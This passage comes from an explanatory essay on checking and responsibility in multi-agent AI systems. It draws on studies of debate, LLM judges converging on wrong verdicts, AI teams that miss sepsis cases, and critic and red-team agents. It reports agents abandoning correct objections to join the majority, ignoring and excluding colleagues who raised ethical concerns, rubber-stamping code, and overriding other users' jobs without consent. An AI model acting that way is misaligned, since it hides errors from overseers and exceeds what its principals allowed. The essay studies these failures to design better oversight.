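*H* is the headroom and *R* is the fraction of it that discussion recovers. *N* is the share of questions that no agent got right at first, and *I* is the fraction of these that the group solves through discussion. *V* is the share that the vote got right, and *L* is the fraction of these that discussion turns wrong. Suppose the vote is right on 70% of questions, the headroom is 12%, and no agent got the other 18% right at first. If discussion recovers 40% of the headroom, solves 5% of the unsolved questions and turns 3% of the right answers wrong, accuracy rises by 4.8 + 0.9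 − 2.1, or 3.6 percentage points. If it turns 10% of the right answers wrong instead, accuracy falls by 1.3 points.

Zhao and colleagues found that discussion improved accuracy by about two percentage points. They applied the same final decision step to answers from before and after discussion, across four groups of agents and five sets of questions. Accuracy rose from 76.5% on the first answers to 78.5% after three rounds. The agents also responded to the content of their peers' reasoning, which contradicts the assumption that agents only count their peers' answers. When the researchers removed every stated answer from a peer's reasoning, correct reasoning still moved agents towards the right answer more than wrong reasoning of the same length did.

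But as the agents talked, they also lost correct minority answers that discussion could have spread to the rest of the group. In one group of four agents, the majority was right on 72.3% of questions at the start, and at least one agent was right on 84%. After five rounds, both figures were 76.3%. The majority had gained four points, but no question remained on which only a minority was right.

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) reports much larger gains. Three agents had to work out which characters in a logic puzzle always tell the truth, which always lie and which one may do either. They discussed one character at a time and then voted. Discussion raised the share of puzzles solved from 17% to 69% with four characters, and from 3% to 36% with eight.

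A stronger model broke ties in the final vote, which may explain part of this, but it cannot explain why the individual agents also improved, from 35% to 77% on the smallest puzzles. Working through the puzzle a second time, step by step, might have helped them even without discussion, and the study did not control for that. Still, logic puzzles are well suited to discussion because a proposed solution is much easier to check than to find.

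Discussion also uses a lot of tokens. In one test by Yoa and colleagues, on 500 mathematics problems, a three-agent discussion used 11,800 tokens per problem and was right 74.8% of the time, while a seven-way vote used 5,200 and was right 86.4% of the time. Their own system, in which a lead agent consults a peer only when it is unsure, used 1,100 and was right 87.2% of the time.

### How agreement hides mistakes

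Disagreement among the checkers matters for oversight, as does their accuracy, because a split vote is a sign to the principal that something may be wrong. Discussion can lead the checkers to agree without correcting a mistake, and the principal then loses that sign.

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) measured this by having seven models from seven companies judge whether computer programs were correct. Each model first gave a verdict alone. In each of three further rounds, it saw the other six verdicts with a short extract of the reasoning and judged again. Shu ran each program against a full set of tests to determine which verdicts were right.

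The judges were unanimous on 39.5% of programs at first, on 95.2% after one round and on 99.3% after three. The majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. At the start the majority was wrong about 24 programs, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of them. At the end it was wrong about 22, and all seven judges agreed on each wrong verdict. In one case a judge correctly found a bug but then dropped its objection, writing that "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation".

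The obvious explanation is that the judges gave in to the majority, and the direction of the changes supports it, since 96% of the verdicts that changed in the first round moved towards the majority of the other six. But Shu also repeated that round under other conditions, and the results complicate the story:

| What the judges saw before their second verdict | Programs with a unanimous verdict |
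|---|---|
| (First verdict, alone) | 43% |
| Nothing new, only a request to look again carefully | 84% |
| Random verdicts with stock explanations | 78% |
| The others' real verdicts, without reasoning | 90% |
| The others' real verdicts and reasoning | 94% |

Most of the disagreement disappeared when the judges reconsidered without any peers. Seeing other judges' verdicts mainly affected which way a judge changed its mind. When those verdicts were random, about 90% of the judges that changed their minds still followed the majority they saw. Seeing the others' reasoning added only about four percentage points of agreement.

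This convergence is rational for an individual judge, because joining a majority that is right 92% of the time will usually improve its own record. But the group gains almost nothing, because its majority stays the same, and it loses the dissent that had marked two thirds of its errors.

The experiment shows little about how discussion works on the hardest cases, because most of them were dropped. Shu excluded a program whenever a judge's reply contained no readable verdict, which left 291 of the original 600. The judges had split four to three on 28.5% of the excluded programs, compared with 3.4% of those that remained. Most of the unreadable replies came from one model, but unanimity rose just as sharply without that model.

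In the logic puzzles, an agent that began in a correct majority ended up right more than 97% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself in 34.4% of the cases where it began in a wrong majority, compared with 30.0% for GPT-5 mini and as few as 3.6% for the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Wu and colleagues also found that agents were better at holding on to a correct minority view than at abandoning a wrong one. Lone dissenters therefore do not always give in, but they struggle to persuade a weak model that is in the majority.

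### When a minority should prevail

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) examines whether to listen to a minority that remains after discussion. Three models from different companies answered 1,754 questions and then discussed them for two rounds. They still disagreed two to one on 686 questions, or 39%, which is far more lasting disagreement than Shu found. Some of it may be due to the instructions, which gave the agents different roles, told one of them to resist conformity, and required all three to declare whether they had changed their minds and why.

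The minority was right in 175 of the 686 splits, or about a quarter. Always siding with it would have lowered overall accuracy by 19 points. The researchers also had GPT-4o read the discussions and decide each split. It overturned the majority 164 times and was wrong in 94 of those cases, which lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

They did better with a small statistical model that used 22 features of the discussion, such as how many endorsements each side received and whether the minority kept bringing new arguments. It overturned only 48 majorities, 39 of them correctly, for a gain of 1.7 points. That gain is slightly overstated because the researchers chose a separate cut-off for each set of questions after seeing which worked best. With the best single cut-off, the gain was 1.1 points.

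A company checking software has an easier choice than this, because it can investigate a split without overturning anything. If the minority is right a quarter of the time and an investigation always settles the matter, investigating every split is worthwhile whenever a missed fault costs more than about three times as much as a needless investigation. A fault that makes a refund system pay twice would easily meet that test.

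### A missing fact and a false one

In most of these studies, every agent had the same material, which limits what discussion can achieve. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), a study of three GPT-5.5 agents that judged whether evidence supported a claim, points out that discussion cannot reveal a source that no agent received. Discussion should help most when the agents know different things.

Anthropic tested that case in 2026 with an exercise psychologists call a hidden profile. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, but individual agents also held private facts that should have led the group to the right one. The agents talked and then voted in each of 400 trials per model.

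Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. The task was easy for a single agent with all the facts, which was right almost every time. According to Anthropic, a group succeeds only if an agent recognises that its private fact matters and the others give that fact more weight than the apparent consensus. Human groups are known to fail in the same way, by discussing mainly what everyone already knows.

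In the second test, one agent, the listener, made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not see. Four scripted informants reported on that world, and one lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, but nobody had told the listener that a source might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

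Telling agents to take a lone dissenter more seriously may reduce the first failure but makes the second worse, and telling them to be more sceptical has the opposite effect. In both the hidden profile and the lying test, one source contradicts the rest, but the dissenter is right only in the hidden profile. An agent with one general level of trust will tend to accept the dissenting claim in both cases or reject it in both.

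The two cases differ in whether anyone else could have known. The other informants had looked at the same part of the world as the liar and reported something different. In the hidden profile, nobody else had seen the private fact, so the others' disagreement was no evidence against it. Suppose one checker reports that the bank's records show a second payment. If two others have read the same records and found no such payment, the report is doubtful. If the other six have read only the code, their approval has almost no bearing on the report, and someone should open the records.

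Anthropic notes that human institutions make trust conditional in roughly this way. Courts discount testimony from people with something to gain but still protect a lone witness, and people who lie risk their reputations. Agents mostly lack such arrangements. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so better judgement can apparently reduce both errors at once. But a company cannot get that result from a given model just by telling it to be more or less trusting.

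### Recording verdicts before any exchange

Each checker should file its verdict before it sees anyone else's, in a record that no checker can edit. This is the most useful precaution, and it takes little effort. Shu's results suggest that the checker should file even before it is asked to reconsider, since a second look alone removed most of the disagreement. The group can still talk afterwards, but the principal will then have the verdicts from before and after, and if an objection has disappeared, the principal has reason to ask what answered it.

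Any outside check should also use the judges' first verdicts, given before discussion. Shu replaced one judge's vote with the result of a partial set of tests, which can change the outcome only when the vote is four to three. On the first verdicts, this corrected the outcome for two of 291 programs, a small gain, and introduced no errors. After one round of discussion, it changed no outcomes.

Filing verdicts first does not solve the hidden profile, where most of the first verdicts would be wrong too and the agents have to exchange what they know. It might help if each checker also filed the facts it relied on, and those facts were circulated while the verdicts stayed sealed. None of these experiments tried that, but it would give a private fact a chance to spread before the checkers could see a majority.

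The main problem with sending every split vote to a person is the workload. Shu's judges were unanimous on only 25% of first verdicts across all 600 programs, so a person would have to review the other three quarters. One way to reduce this is to start with the closest votes, because the majority was right on 65% of the four-to-three splits and on 85.5% of everything else. That order would work badly for the refund change, because a subtle fault that one checker in seven notices produces a six-to-one vote, which would be near the bottom of the pile. An objection that comes with a reproducible second payment should go to the top, however many checkers approved the change.

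## Who acts when something is wrong

Even when an objection is ranked first, someone still has to be responsible for acting on it. Suppose one of the seven checkers suspects that the refund code could pay twice, but the fault is in a part that another agent wrote. The checker could fix the code, hold the release, tell the others, or assume that whoever owns that part is dealing with it. If every checker makes that assumption, the change goes out with a fault that several of them had noticed. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because others could deal with it.

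### Bystanders and rocket engineers

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, wanted to explain why 38 neighbours had reportedly witnessed a murder in New York without calling the police. The newspaper story was wrong, but the experiment doesn't depend on it. Each student sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom with recorded voices that they took to be other students. One of the voices then seemed to have an epileptic seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before the voice cut out. The figure was 62% among those who thought one other person was listening, and 31% among those who thought four others were.

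A bigger group also contains more people who might help. If each of *n* listeners acts with probability *P*, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ, which comes to 85% for one listener, 86% for two and 84% for five. By the end of the seizure, the extra listeners had made almost no difference to the victim's chance of getting help, but early on they lowered it. After 45 seconds, it was about 50% with one listener and zero with five. These figures are rough, because each condition had only 13 to 26 students and the groups of helpers are hypothetical.

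Darley and Latané suggested that a listener in a group bears only part of the duty and part of the blame, and can suppose that someone else has already acted. The students who stayed in their rooms were not indifferent. Many were trembling, and asked whether the victim was all right. If agents behave similarly, training each one to care more about safety may not be enough. (The term "bystander effect" also has a looser use in AI research: Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, apply it to models that reason less independently under simulated peer pressure, which is closer to conformity.)

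Formal roles do not always solve the problem. In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up after launch, killing its crew of seven, because of a badly designed joint in a booster rocket. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that managers at NASA and its contractor first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. NASA's own engineers had judged the design unacceptable. NASA also had a safety staff, but the commission found that nobody thought to invite them to the teleconference with the contractor on the eve of the launch, and none of them sat on the team that made the key decisions during the countdown. As a result, nobody with a duty to press the engineers' objection took part in the decision.

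### Teams that missed sepsis

AI teams can fail in much the same way. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents with a single agent on business and software tasks. The teams did better on the business goals and worse on the ethical ones. When some agents raised ethical concerns by email, the others ignored the concerns and then left those agents off later emails. Agents reviewing code tended to run the existing tests and approve the code.

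In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause and a remedy. In their main task, agents wrote software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents worked from 400 patient records, and the researchers tested the software on another 100, including 28 sepsis cases. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

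No software could meet both goals. Treating 27 of the 28 sepsis patients and nobody else would cost $1,445 per patient on average. A budget of $1,000 pays for treating 14 people, at best half of the sepsis cases. The agents knew both goals and had to choose between them.

In the basic team, a manager agent divided the work into eight parts, one for each of eight coders. All nine agents ran on the same model. The coders could edit the shared code but could not message one another. The manager could read the code but had no tools for editing it. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the finished software caught. The researchers ran each set-up about 30 times per model.

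Teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, scored about 59 percentage points lower than a single Mythos Preview agent. The drop was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The basic Mythos Preview teams must have caught fewer than one case in six, because the best remedy later raised their average by 84 points and no score can exceed 100%.

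A second task gave no sign that the problem grows with capability, although the first might suggest it does. The agents built a news recommender that picked 50 articles out of 90, half of which were misinformation. It was supposed to keep misinformation to 5% of the list and attract five million views, but the misinformation tended to be more popular. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of between 12 and 17. Neither goal could be met, even on its own. The test set had only 45 genuine articles, so a full list was at least 10% misinformation, and the most popular possible list would have drawn 4.3 million views. The scores therefore reflect which goal a team favoured rather than whether it met a standard.

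In the third set of tasks, agents wrote consulting proposals, some for clients who wanted something unethical, such as a way around sanctions. Another model graded the proposals against the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude. Teams of Opus 4.1 clearly scored worse than a single agent, teams of Opus 4.7 sometimes did, and the other models had smaller gaps. The comparison had to leave out runs that produced no proposal, which in the worst case, Sonnet 4.6 working alone under business-first instructions, removed 124 of 150 runs. If many of those were refusals, which seems likely, the comparison understates how careful the single agents were.

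### Failing to look and failing to act

To find out where the sepsis teams went wrong, Srinivasan and colleagues had Sonnet 4.6 read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had run the complete software on real data, and whether any had seen it miss sepsis patients. If an agent had seen such misses, Sonnet also recorded whether an agent tried to fix the problem, said that a particular colleague should fix it, argued that it needed no fixing, or let it pass. Sonnet had to support each positive label with a quotation from the transcript.

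Mythos Preview teams tested the complete software less often than single agents did, saw the harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix it when they saw it. Across the five models, an agent noticed the harm in about 27% of the basic teams' runs. Much of the problem therefore arose before any agent had to decide whether to speak up. Each coder worked on its own part, and often no agent ran the complete software.

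A statistical analysis of 1,054 runs suggests that these behaviours account for most of the gap. Single agents caught, on average across the models, 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than basic teams did. Adjusting for whether anyone tested the complete software reduced the difference to 18 points, and adjusting for whether anyone saw the harm reduced it to 17. When the analysis also adjusted for attempts to fix the problem, the difference fell to 4 points, which could easily be due to chance.

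The figure for fixing includes some of the effect of discovery, because an agent can't fix a fault that nobody has found. The last step therefore doesn't show that acting matters far more than looking. The researchers also observed these behaviours rather than assigning them, so runs with a fix may have differed in other ways. Sonnet had each run's final score when it applied the labels, which may have influenced its reading despite the rule about quotations.

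The explanation is much weaker for the news recommender, where the same behaviours accounted for 16% of the gap, a share that was not statistically significant. An agent noticed the misinformation in only 7% of the basic teams' runs, and with Mythos Preview none did. A finding by Shen and colleagues on an earlier version of this task may help explain this. Single agents usually added fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, but teams almost never did. When a manager divides up a job, any requirement it leaves out of the individual instructions tends to go unmet.

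There is a good reason for agents to behave this way. Developers train them to follow instructions closely, and an agent that rewrote other agents' work whenever it disapproved would also be dangerous. But nine agents can all stay within their assignments while no one is assigned to make the whole system safe.

### Which remedies worked

Srinivasan and colleagues tried to close the gap in several ways. The simplest was a group chat where the manager and all eight coders could post. It helped Mythos Preview a great deal on the sepsis task and Opus 4.7 somewhat, but did little for the other three models.

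The researchers tried peer review in three forms: a separate reviewer for each coder, coders reviewing one another, and the manager reviewing everything. A coder could not finish its part until the reviewer approved it. None of these reliably closed the gap. They then told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system, test for it and send back anything that raised a concern, but this was also unreliable.

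The most likely reason is that each review still covered only one part. The dangerous behaviour appears when all eight parts run together, and a reviewer may have to approve the third part before the other five exist. In the refund system, one reviewer could correctly confirm that the code retries after a time-out, and another that the payment module pays the amount requested. Both parts would pass review, but the customer would still get the money twice. This explanation is partly conjecture, because the statistical analysis did not cover the review set-ups, but it fits the rubber-stamping that Shen and colleagues saw.

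Another approach was to tell every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem, whoever's part it came from. This remedy is the closest to a pure swarm, and it did not reliably work either. Requiring coders to report safety concerns to the manager, who would decide what to do, was also not reliable. That rule put the manager in charge of the decision, but the manager still depended on the coders to notice and repair the problem.

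The designated safety lead was more successful. The manager gave one of the eight coders responsibility for the safety of the complete system, with permission to change any file. Separately, the researchers had the manager write a document setting out the system's safety requirements before it divided up the work, and share it with every coder. They also combined the two. The table shows how many more percentage points of sepsis cases were caught than by the basic team:

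| | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 54.2 | 15.9 | −2.8 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| Safety document | 53.5 | 15.8 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 10.5 |
| Safety lead | 78.9 | 23.1 | 37.6 | 15.9 | −0.6 |
| Lead and document | 84.2 | 29.0 | 36.1 | 19.1 | 10.9 |
| Single agent, for comparison | 59.5 | 35.7 | 34.8 | 0.9 | 4.7 |

The lead and the document seem to work differently. Teams with a lead tested the complete software more, found more harm and fixed more of it. The document hardly changed any of that, but it probably made the coders more cautious within their own parts. This would explain why using both was the most reliable remedy.

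On the news task, the combination brought four of the five models to within a few points of a single agent and left Opus 4.6 about 8 points short. The lead alone added only 1.5 points on average, which may not be a real effect. For consulting proposals written by Opus 4.1, an ethics lead outside the chain of command alone lifted the team above the single agent, and adding the document helped further.

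These results come only from Anthropic's models, and every agent was cooperative, so the study offers no evidence about a malicious safety lead. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with two OpenAI models, but that is weak evidence of a difference between developers because GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when working alone and GPT-5-mini often failed to send or format its emails properly.

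A higher safety score also doesn't always mean a better result. Software that treats every patient catches every case, but at four times the permitted cost. 31% of the sepsis runs had a perfect score, so some of the combined remedy's advantage over single agents may just be overtreatment.

Srinivasan and colleagues used the single agent as their standard because it shows how the same model performs when it sees the whole problem. This comparison isolates the effect of teamwork, but the standard can be low. If the basic Mythos Preview team caught at most 16% of cases, the single agent caught at most about 75%, far short of the 95% goal. A team that matched the single agent would still miss at least about a quarter of the patients.

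### Agents that serve different people

The nine agents in the sepsis task had the same principal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied teams in which each agent serves a different person and all of them draw on one resource. They compared each team with a coordinator, a single agent that serves everyone. The figures below are for Claude Opus 5, in teams whose agents could message one another:

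| Shared resource | Agents in the team | Coordinator | Team | What helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight budget for AI jobs | 4, 8 or 16 | 64% of the best possible value | 30% | A team lead |
| Time to test and merge code before a release | 4 | 92% of the best possible value | 81% | A known order of priority |
| A clinic's full calendar | 17 to 52 | 84% of urgent cases handled properly | 71% | Stricter booking instructions |
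| A group order or booking | 4, 8 or 16 | About twice the team's success rate | | A block on checking out with unread messages |

The overnight budget is the clearest example of agents leaving things to one another. Researchers had queued more jobs than the budget could pay for, so someone had to cut the less important ones. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents in teams of four took any action, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen. On average, that is between two and three active agents in each small team and fewer than two in each large one. Darley and Latané's bystanders also did less individually in larger groups, but those groups did not produce fewer helpers. The comparison between team sizes is imperfect because the larger teams had different jobs and budgets.

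Paliskara and colleagues then added a team lead with no jobs of its own. In one version only the lead could change jobs, and in the other it gave advice. Both versions beat the leaderless team at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points of the best possible value. In teams of four and eight, a lead told to rank jobs strictly by value even beat the coordinator. This comparison slightly favours the lead, because it was told to put the budget where it would do the most good, while the coordinator was told to do its best for everyone.

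A lead did not help with group orders, where the team succeeded if the final order respected one person's specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. When the researchers reran failed orders with Opus 5, 47% succeeded with one agent in sole control of the checkout, compared with 46% when nothing was changed. The request had nearly always been sent to the agent that checked out, but often it had not yet entered that agent's working context. Blocking the checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73%.

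At the clinic, the agents mostly failed to act on what they knew. An urgent patient could get an appointment only if an agent moved a routine one, but Opus 5's agents often booked a later day instead. Three instructions raised the team's success rate from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's rate, without a lead agent. They told each agent not to put urgent patients off with an alternative, to act on information received through another caller, and to book before ending the call.

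This seems to conflict with the sepsis study, where instructions to every coder did not work. The difference may be that each clinic agent already had its own patient, so the instruction gave a particular agent a specific task and a time to do it, while the sepsis instruction gave eight agents the same general duty. If that is right, a swarm needs a lead, or some equivalent, for duties that concern the whole, such as setting priorities or testing the finished system, but not for work that can be split into a separate part for each member.

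Some agents took charge without being asked. In the budget setting, the GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually produced more value than runs of the same scenario without it. A company might like the extra output, but it probably wouldn't want agents that override one another whenever they think they know better. Giving one agent explicit authority is a more orderly way to get the same decisions made.

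### What is left of a pure swarm

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, proved that removing shared responsibility altogether has a drawback. They count an agent as responsible for an outcome if, at some point, it could have prevented that outcome whatever the others did. Responsibility is diffused when two or more agents are responsible for the same outcome. If an American president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override him, either could have made the bill law, so both are responsible for its failure.

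The theorem covers procedures in which agents act in turn and see every earlier move. Any such procedure that never diffuses responsibility must be an "elected dictatorship", in which the agents' moves always lead to a point where one agent alone can choose any outcome. With only two agents, one is a dictator from the start.

Suppose the seven checkers look at the refund change in turn and any of them can block it for good. If the faulty change goes out, all seven are responsible, because each could have stopped it. Madison's checks and balances diffuse responsibility in the same way, which is a reason not to treat this kind of diffusion as a fault to eliminate. Seven agents who can each block a release still provide seven chances to stop it. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that the theorem is about who could have prevented an outcome, whereas their experiments measure whether agents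 do less in a team.

A simultaneous secret vote falls outside the theorem and needs no dictator. But in a majority vote of seven, no single voter can guarantee the result, so by Naumov and Tao's definition nobody is responsible for it. Sealed first verdicts have a similar weakness, because they preserve what each checker thought but don't assign anyone to act on it.

For a fault that appears only in the finished system, the best-supported remedy is therefore to give one agent a duty and a power that its peers lack, which is a step away from a pure swarm. The role need not be permanent. The swarm could choose a different lead for each release, and the other agents could still place holds. The refund lead would have to run the whole payment process, including a time-out just after the bank has paid, and answer every objection before the release.

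The lead in the sepsis study was a coder that could edit any file, so it could end up approving its own repairs, which separating author from reviewer is meant to prevent. That would need to change before the lead handled payments. A refund lead should be able to hold the release and order a repair, but another agent should check any code the lead writes.

The other six might also check less carefully once they are told that the lead is in charge of safety. The company would then pay for seven checkers but get little more protection than one provides. Having the six file their verdicts before the lead does would not prevent this, but the company would get some warning if the six began to report fewer faults.

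## Agents assigned to oppose: critics, devil's advocates and red teams

A refund lead has to get the change released as well as keep it safe, so it has some reason not to look too hard for faults. A company can separate the two jobs by adding an agent whose only task is to show what is wrong. The red-team agent is one example. A critic looks for faults in finished work, and a devil's advocate argues against the decision a group is leaning towards. (Judged debate, in which two agents argue opposite sides before a judge, is a more formal version of the idea.)

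### How the role works in a team

The opponent's instructions matter because language models tend to agree with whatever people show them. *IACDM* (2026), a proposed method for developing software with AI, attributes this to training on human feedback and warns that a general request for criticism produces only superficial remarks. It instead gives the critic a list of specific kinds of failure to look for. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) tells critics to point out errors in an answer and never asks whether they agree with it. *The Confident Liar* (2026) is stricter and requires a critic of a mathematical solution to check every step, identify the first wrong one and work out an alternative from there. The critic must also show its own working if it confirms or denies the final answer.

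The author's reasoning can sway the opponent, so it also matters what the opponent sees. For the refund change, the red-team agent should probably start with the code, the requirements and a test copy of the payment system. It can read the author's explanation after recording its own findings.

The opponent also needs the right incentive, which for a language model is mostly the score it gets in training. Rewarding it for every fault it reports would teach it to invent faults. *MADA-RL* (2026), a training method for small models, rewards a critic for being right, relative to the agents whose answers it reviews. The accuracy part of the score gives two points for a right answer, then subtracts twice the share of those agents that were right. A critic with the right answer therefore scores 1.5 if a quarter of the agents were right and 0.5 if three quarters were. A wrong answer always scores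 two points less than a right one would, so the critic never gains by objecting for the sake of it.

Designs differ most in how much power they give the opponent. In *An LLM System for Autonomous Variational Quantum Circuit Design* (2026), a critic lists objections to an idea and another agent, the advocate, decides which need a response. The advocate then revises the idea and sends it back to the critic, for at most three rounds. This is quick, but the agent defending the idea also judges the objections to it.

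Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026), in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, describe a stronger role for critics in a financial analysis product made by their company, Isotopes AI. A planning agent sets the acceptance criteria before work starts, and the user approves them. Other agents write and run the code. Critics, which use models from a different provider, can veto the result, and the coding agents cannot overrule them. After a veto, the coding agents try again. If they keep failing, or if critics reject the work for conflicting reasons, the matter goes to a person.

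A veto of this kind suits the refund change better than advice the author can ignore. Madison's worry about absolute vetoes still applies, but fixing the criteria in advance makes it harder for a critic to keep adding demands, and a person can settle a deadlock.

### Why pay two agents to disagree

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, gave an economic argument for having one agent look for reasons to release the change and another look for reasons to stop it, instead of having one neutral agent do both. The argument applies when an employer can reward investigators only for the decision that follows, because the evidence itself is hard to specify in a contract. For example, a client can easily see whether a lawyer won the case, but not how thoroughly the lawyer searched for evidence.

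Suppose the company is running the refund change as a small trial. It can release the change to everyone, withdraw it or continue the trial. An investigator can search for evidence that the change works well or for evidence that it is dangerous. Either search costs $10 of effort and succeeds 60% of the time. The company will release the change if it receives only favourable evidence, withdraw it if it receives only unfavourable evidence, and continue the trial if it receives both or neither.

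The company could promise one neutral investigator a reward whenever the trial ends in either a release or a withdrawal. An investigator that searches on only one side will earn the reward 60% of the time. If it searches on both sides, it earns nothing when both searches fail or when both succeed and the findings conflict. It earns the reward only when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The second search costs another $10 and makes the reward less likely, so no reward is large enough to make it worthwhile.

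Now suppose the company hires two investigators and rewards one only for a release and the other only for a withdrawal. Each earns its reward when its own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens 24% of the time. A reward of about $42 ($10 / 0.24) is just enough to make each of them search. Each receives $10 on average, so the company pays an average of $20 in total, which is what the two searches cost.

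In general, if a search costs *K* and succeeds with probability *x*, two advocates each need a reward of *K* / (*x*(1 − *x*)). One neutral investigator needs *K* / (*x*(1 − 2*x*)) to search both sides, and no reward is enough if *x* is one half or more. With *x* at 40%, the investigator's reward would be $125 and would cost the company $60 on average, three times as much as two advocates.

The argument is weaker when the company can reward evidence directly. It could then pay one investigator about $17 per finding and get both searches for the same $20. Anyone can check a red-team agent's demonstration of a second payment, so this simpler scheme may often be enough. The model fits better when evidence is hard to grade, such as an argument that the new code will be difficult to maintain. Advocates also have a reason to hide what hurts their side. An agent arguing for release gains nothing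 by reporting a double refund it notices, so the company must rely on the opponent to find it too.

*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) gives a reason to let the opponent search second. Suppose both agents search over a longer period and the advocate of release finds its evidence early. The opponent can no longer get the change withdrawn, so it will stop looking unless the company also rewards it for keeping the trial going. But the trial also continues when nobody finds anything, so the company would sometimes pay an opponent that had done no work. If the opponent starts after the advocate's search has ended, the company can base the reward on what that search found. It can offer about $17 for preventing a release if there is favourable evidence, or for getting the change withdrawn if there is none. This slows the decision, but a critic usually has to wait for finished work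 anyway.

### Devil's advocates in human groups

Research on people gives assigned opposition some support. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise a meta-analysis by Charles Schwenk (1990), which found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who weren't. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that past studies found both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates a plan against a rival plan, more effective than taking expert advice without any conflict.

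A person who really disagrees seems to help more than one assigned to disagree. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to hold the view they argued for, one known to hold the opposite view, and one whose real view was unknown. People produced more and better solutions with the sincere dissenter than with any of the three. In an earlier study, a devil's advocate had mainly led people to think of more support for what they already believed.

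In an experiment that Nemeth recounts in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each learned that two others shared her preference for a low amount. Another person argued for a high amount, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The experimenters had written the messages beforehand and used the same ones in both conditions, so better arguments can't explain the difference between the effects of sincere and assigned dissent in this experiment. In an interview, Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that real disagreement stimulates other people's thinking, whereas nobody can properly argue with someone who is pretending.

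The same pattern appears in how groups look for information. In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), 201 employees and managers worked in groups of three. Initial disagreement among members reduced their tendency to seek support for their favoured option more than a devil's advocate did. But an assigned opponent can still help when each member knows something the others don't. In *Uncovering hidden profiles* (2013), Waddell, Roberto and Yoon found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, although they also had more personal conflict. They warn that the benefit may shrink when the shared facts point more strongly to the wrong option.

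It's unclear how much of this applies to agents. If devil's advocates are less effective because listeners discount assigned objections, evidence can make up for it, since a reproducible second payment is just as convincing when the critic was told to look for it. But a sincere dissenter usually disagrees for a reason, such as different information or a different way of thinking, and Nemeth's experiment removed that advantage by using identical arguments. A critic that runs on the same model as the author and is told to object has no such reason, and the studies of correlated errors suggest that this lack of independence will matter a good deal.

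### How the team of rivals performed

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues report that their system intercepted over 90% of errors before users saw them, based on 522 sessions of real use. The critics accepted the first attempt in 130 sessions. The other 392 needed correction. In 351 of these, the agents reached a result that the user did not reject, and in the remaining 41 the user rejected it. The reported success rate of 92.1% counts both the 130 sessions and the 351. Because the critics caught nothing in the 130, the relevant share is 351 out of 392, or 89.5%.

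That share still assumes that every veto was justified. The paper acknowledges that nobody checked whether the critics had sent back sound work. If half of the 351 corrected sessions had needed no correction, the critics would have caught about 81% of the real errors. A session also counts as a success whenever the user accepts the result, and users miss mistakes too.

Many of the catches were probably easy. A critic that reviewed code made 337 of the 351, and the errors it caught included syntax errors and misuse of other software, which often show up as soon as the code runs. The final critic had to judge whether the result met the user's needs, which is closer to the problem of the double refund. It corrected only 7 of the 48 sessions that the earlier critics had not fixed.

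The company also compared the team with a single agent on one task, matching nine invoices against an expense report and finding a $40 discrepancy. The single agent succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and the team in 18 of 20. With so few attempts, the team would lead by this much about one time in thirteen even if the two were equally good. The team took 4.2 minutes per attempt, compared with one or two for the single agent. Three attempts by the single agent would have taken about as long, but a majority vote among them would be right only 65% of the time if their errors were independent. The critics therefore probably contributed something beyond extra computing time.

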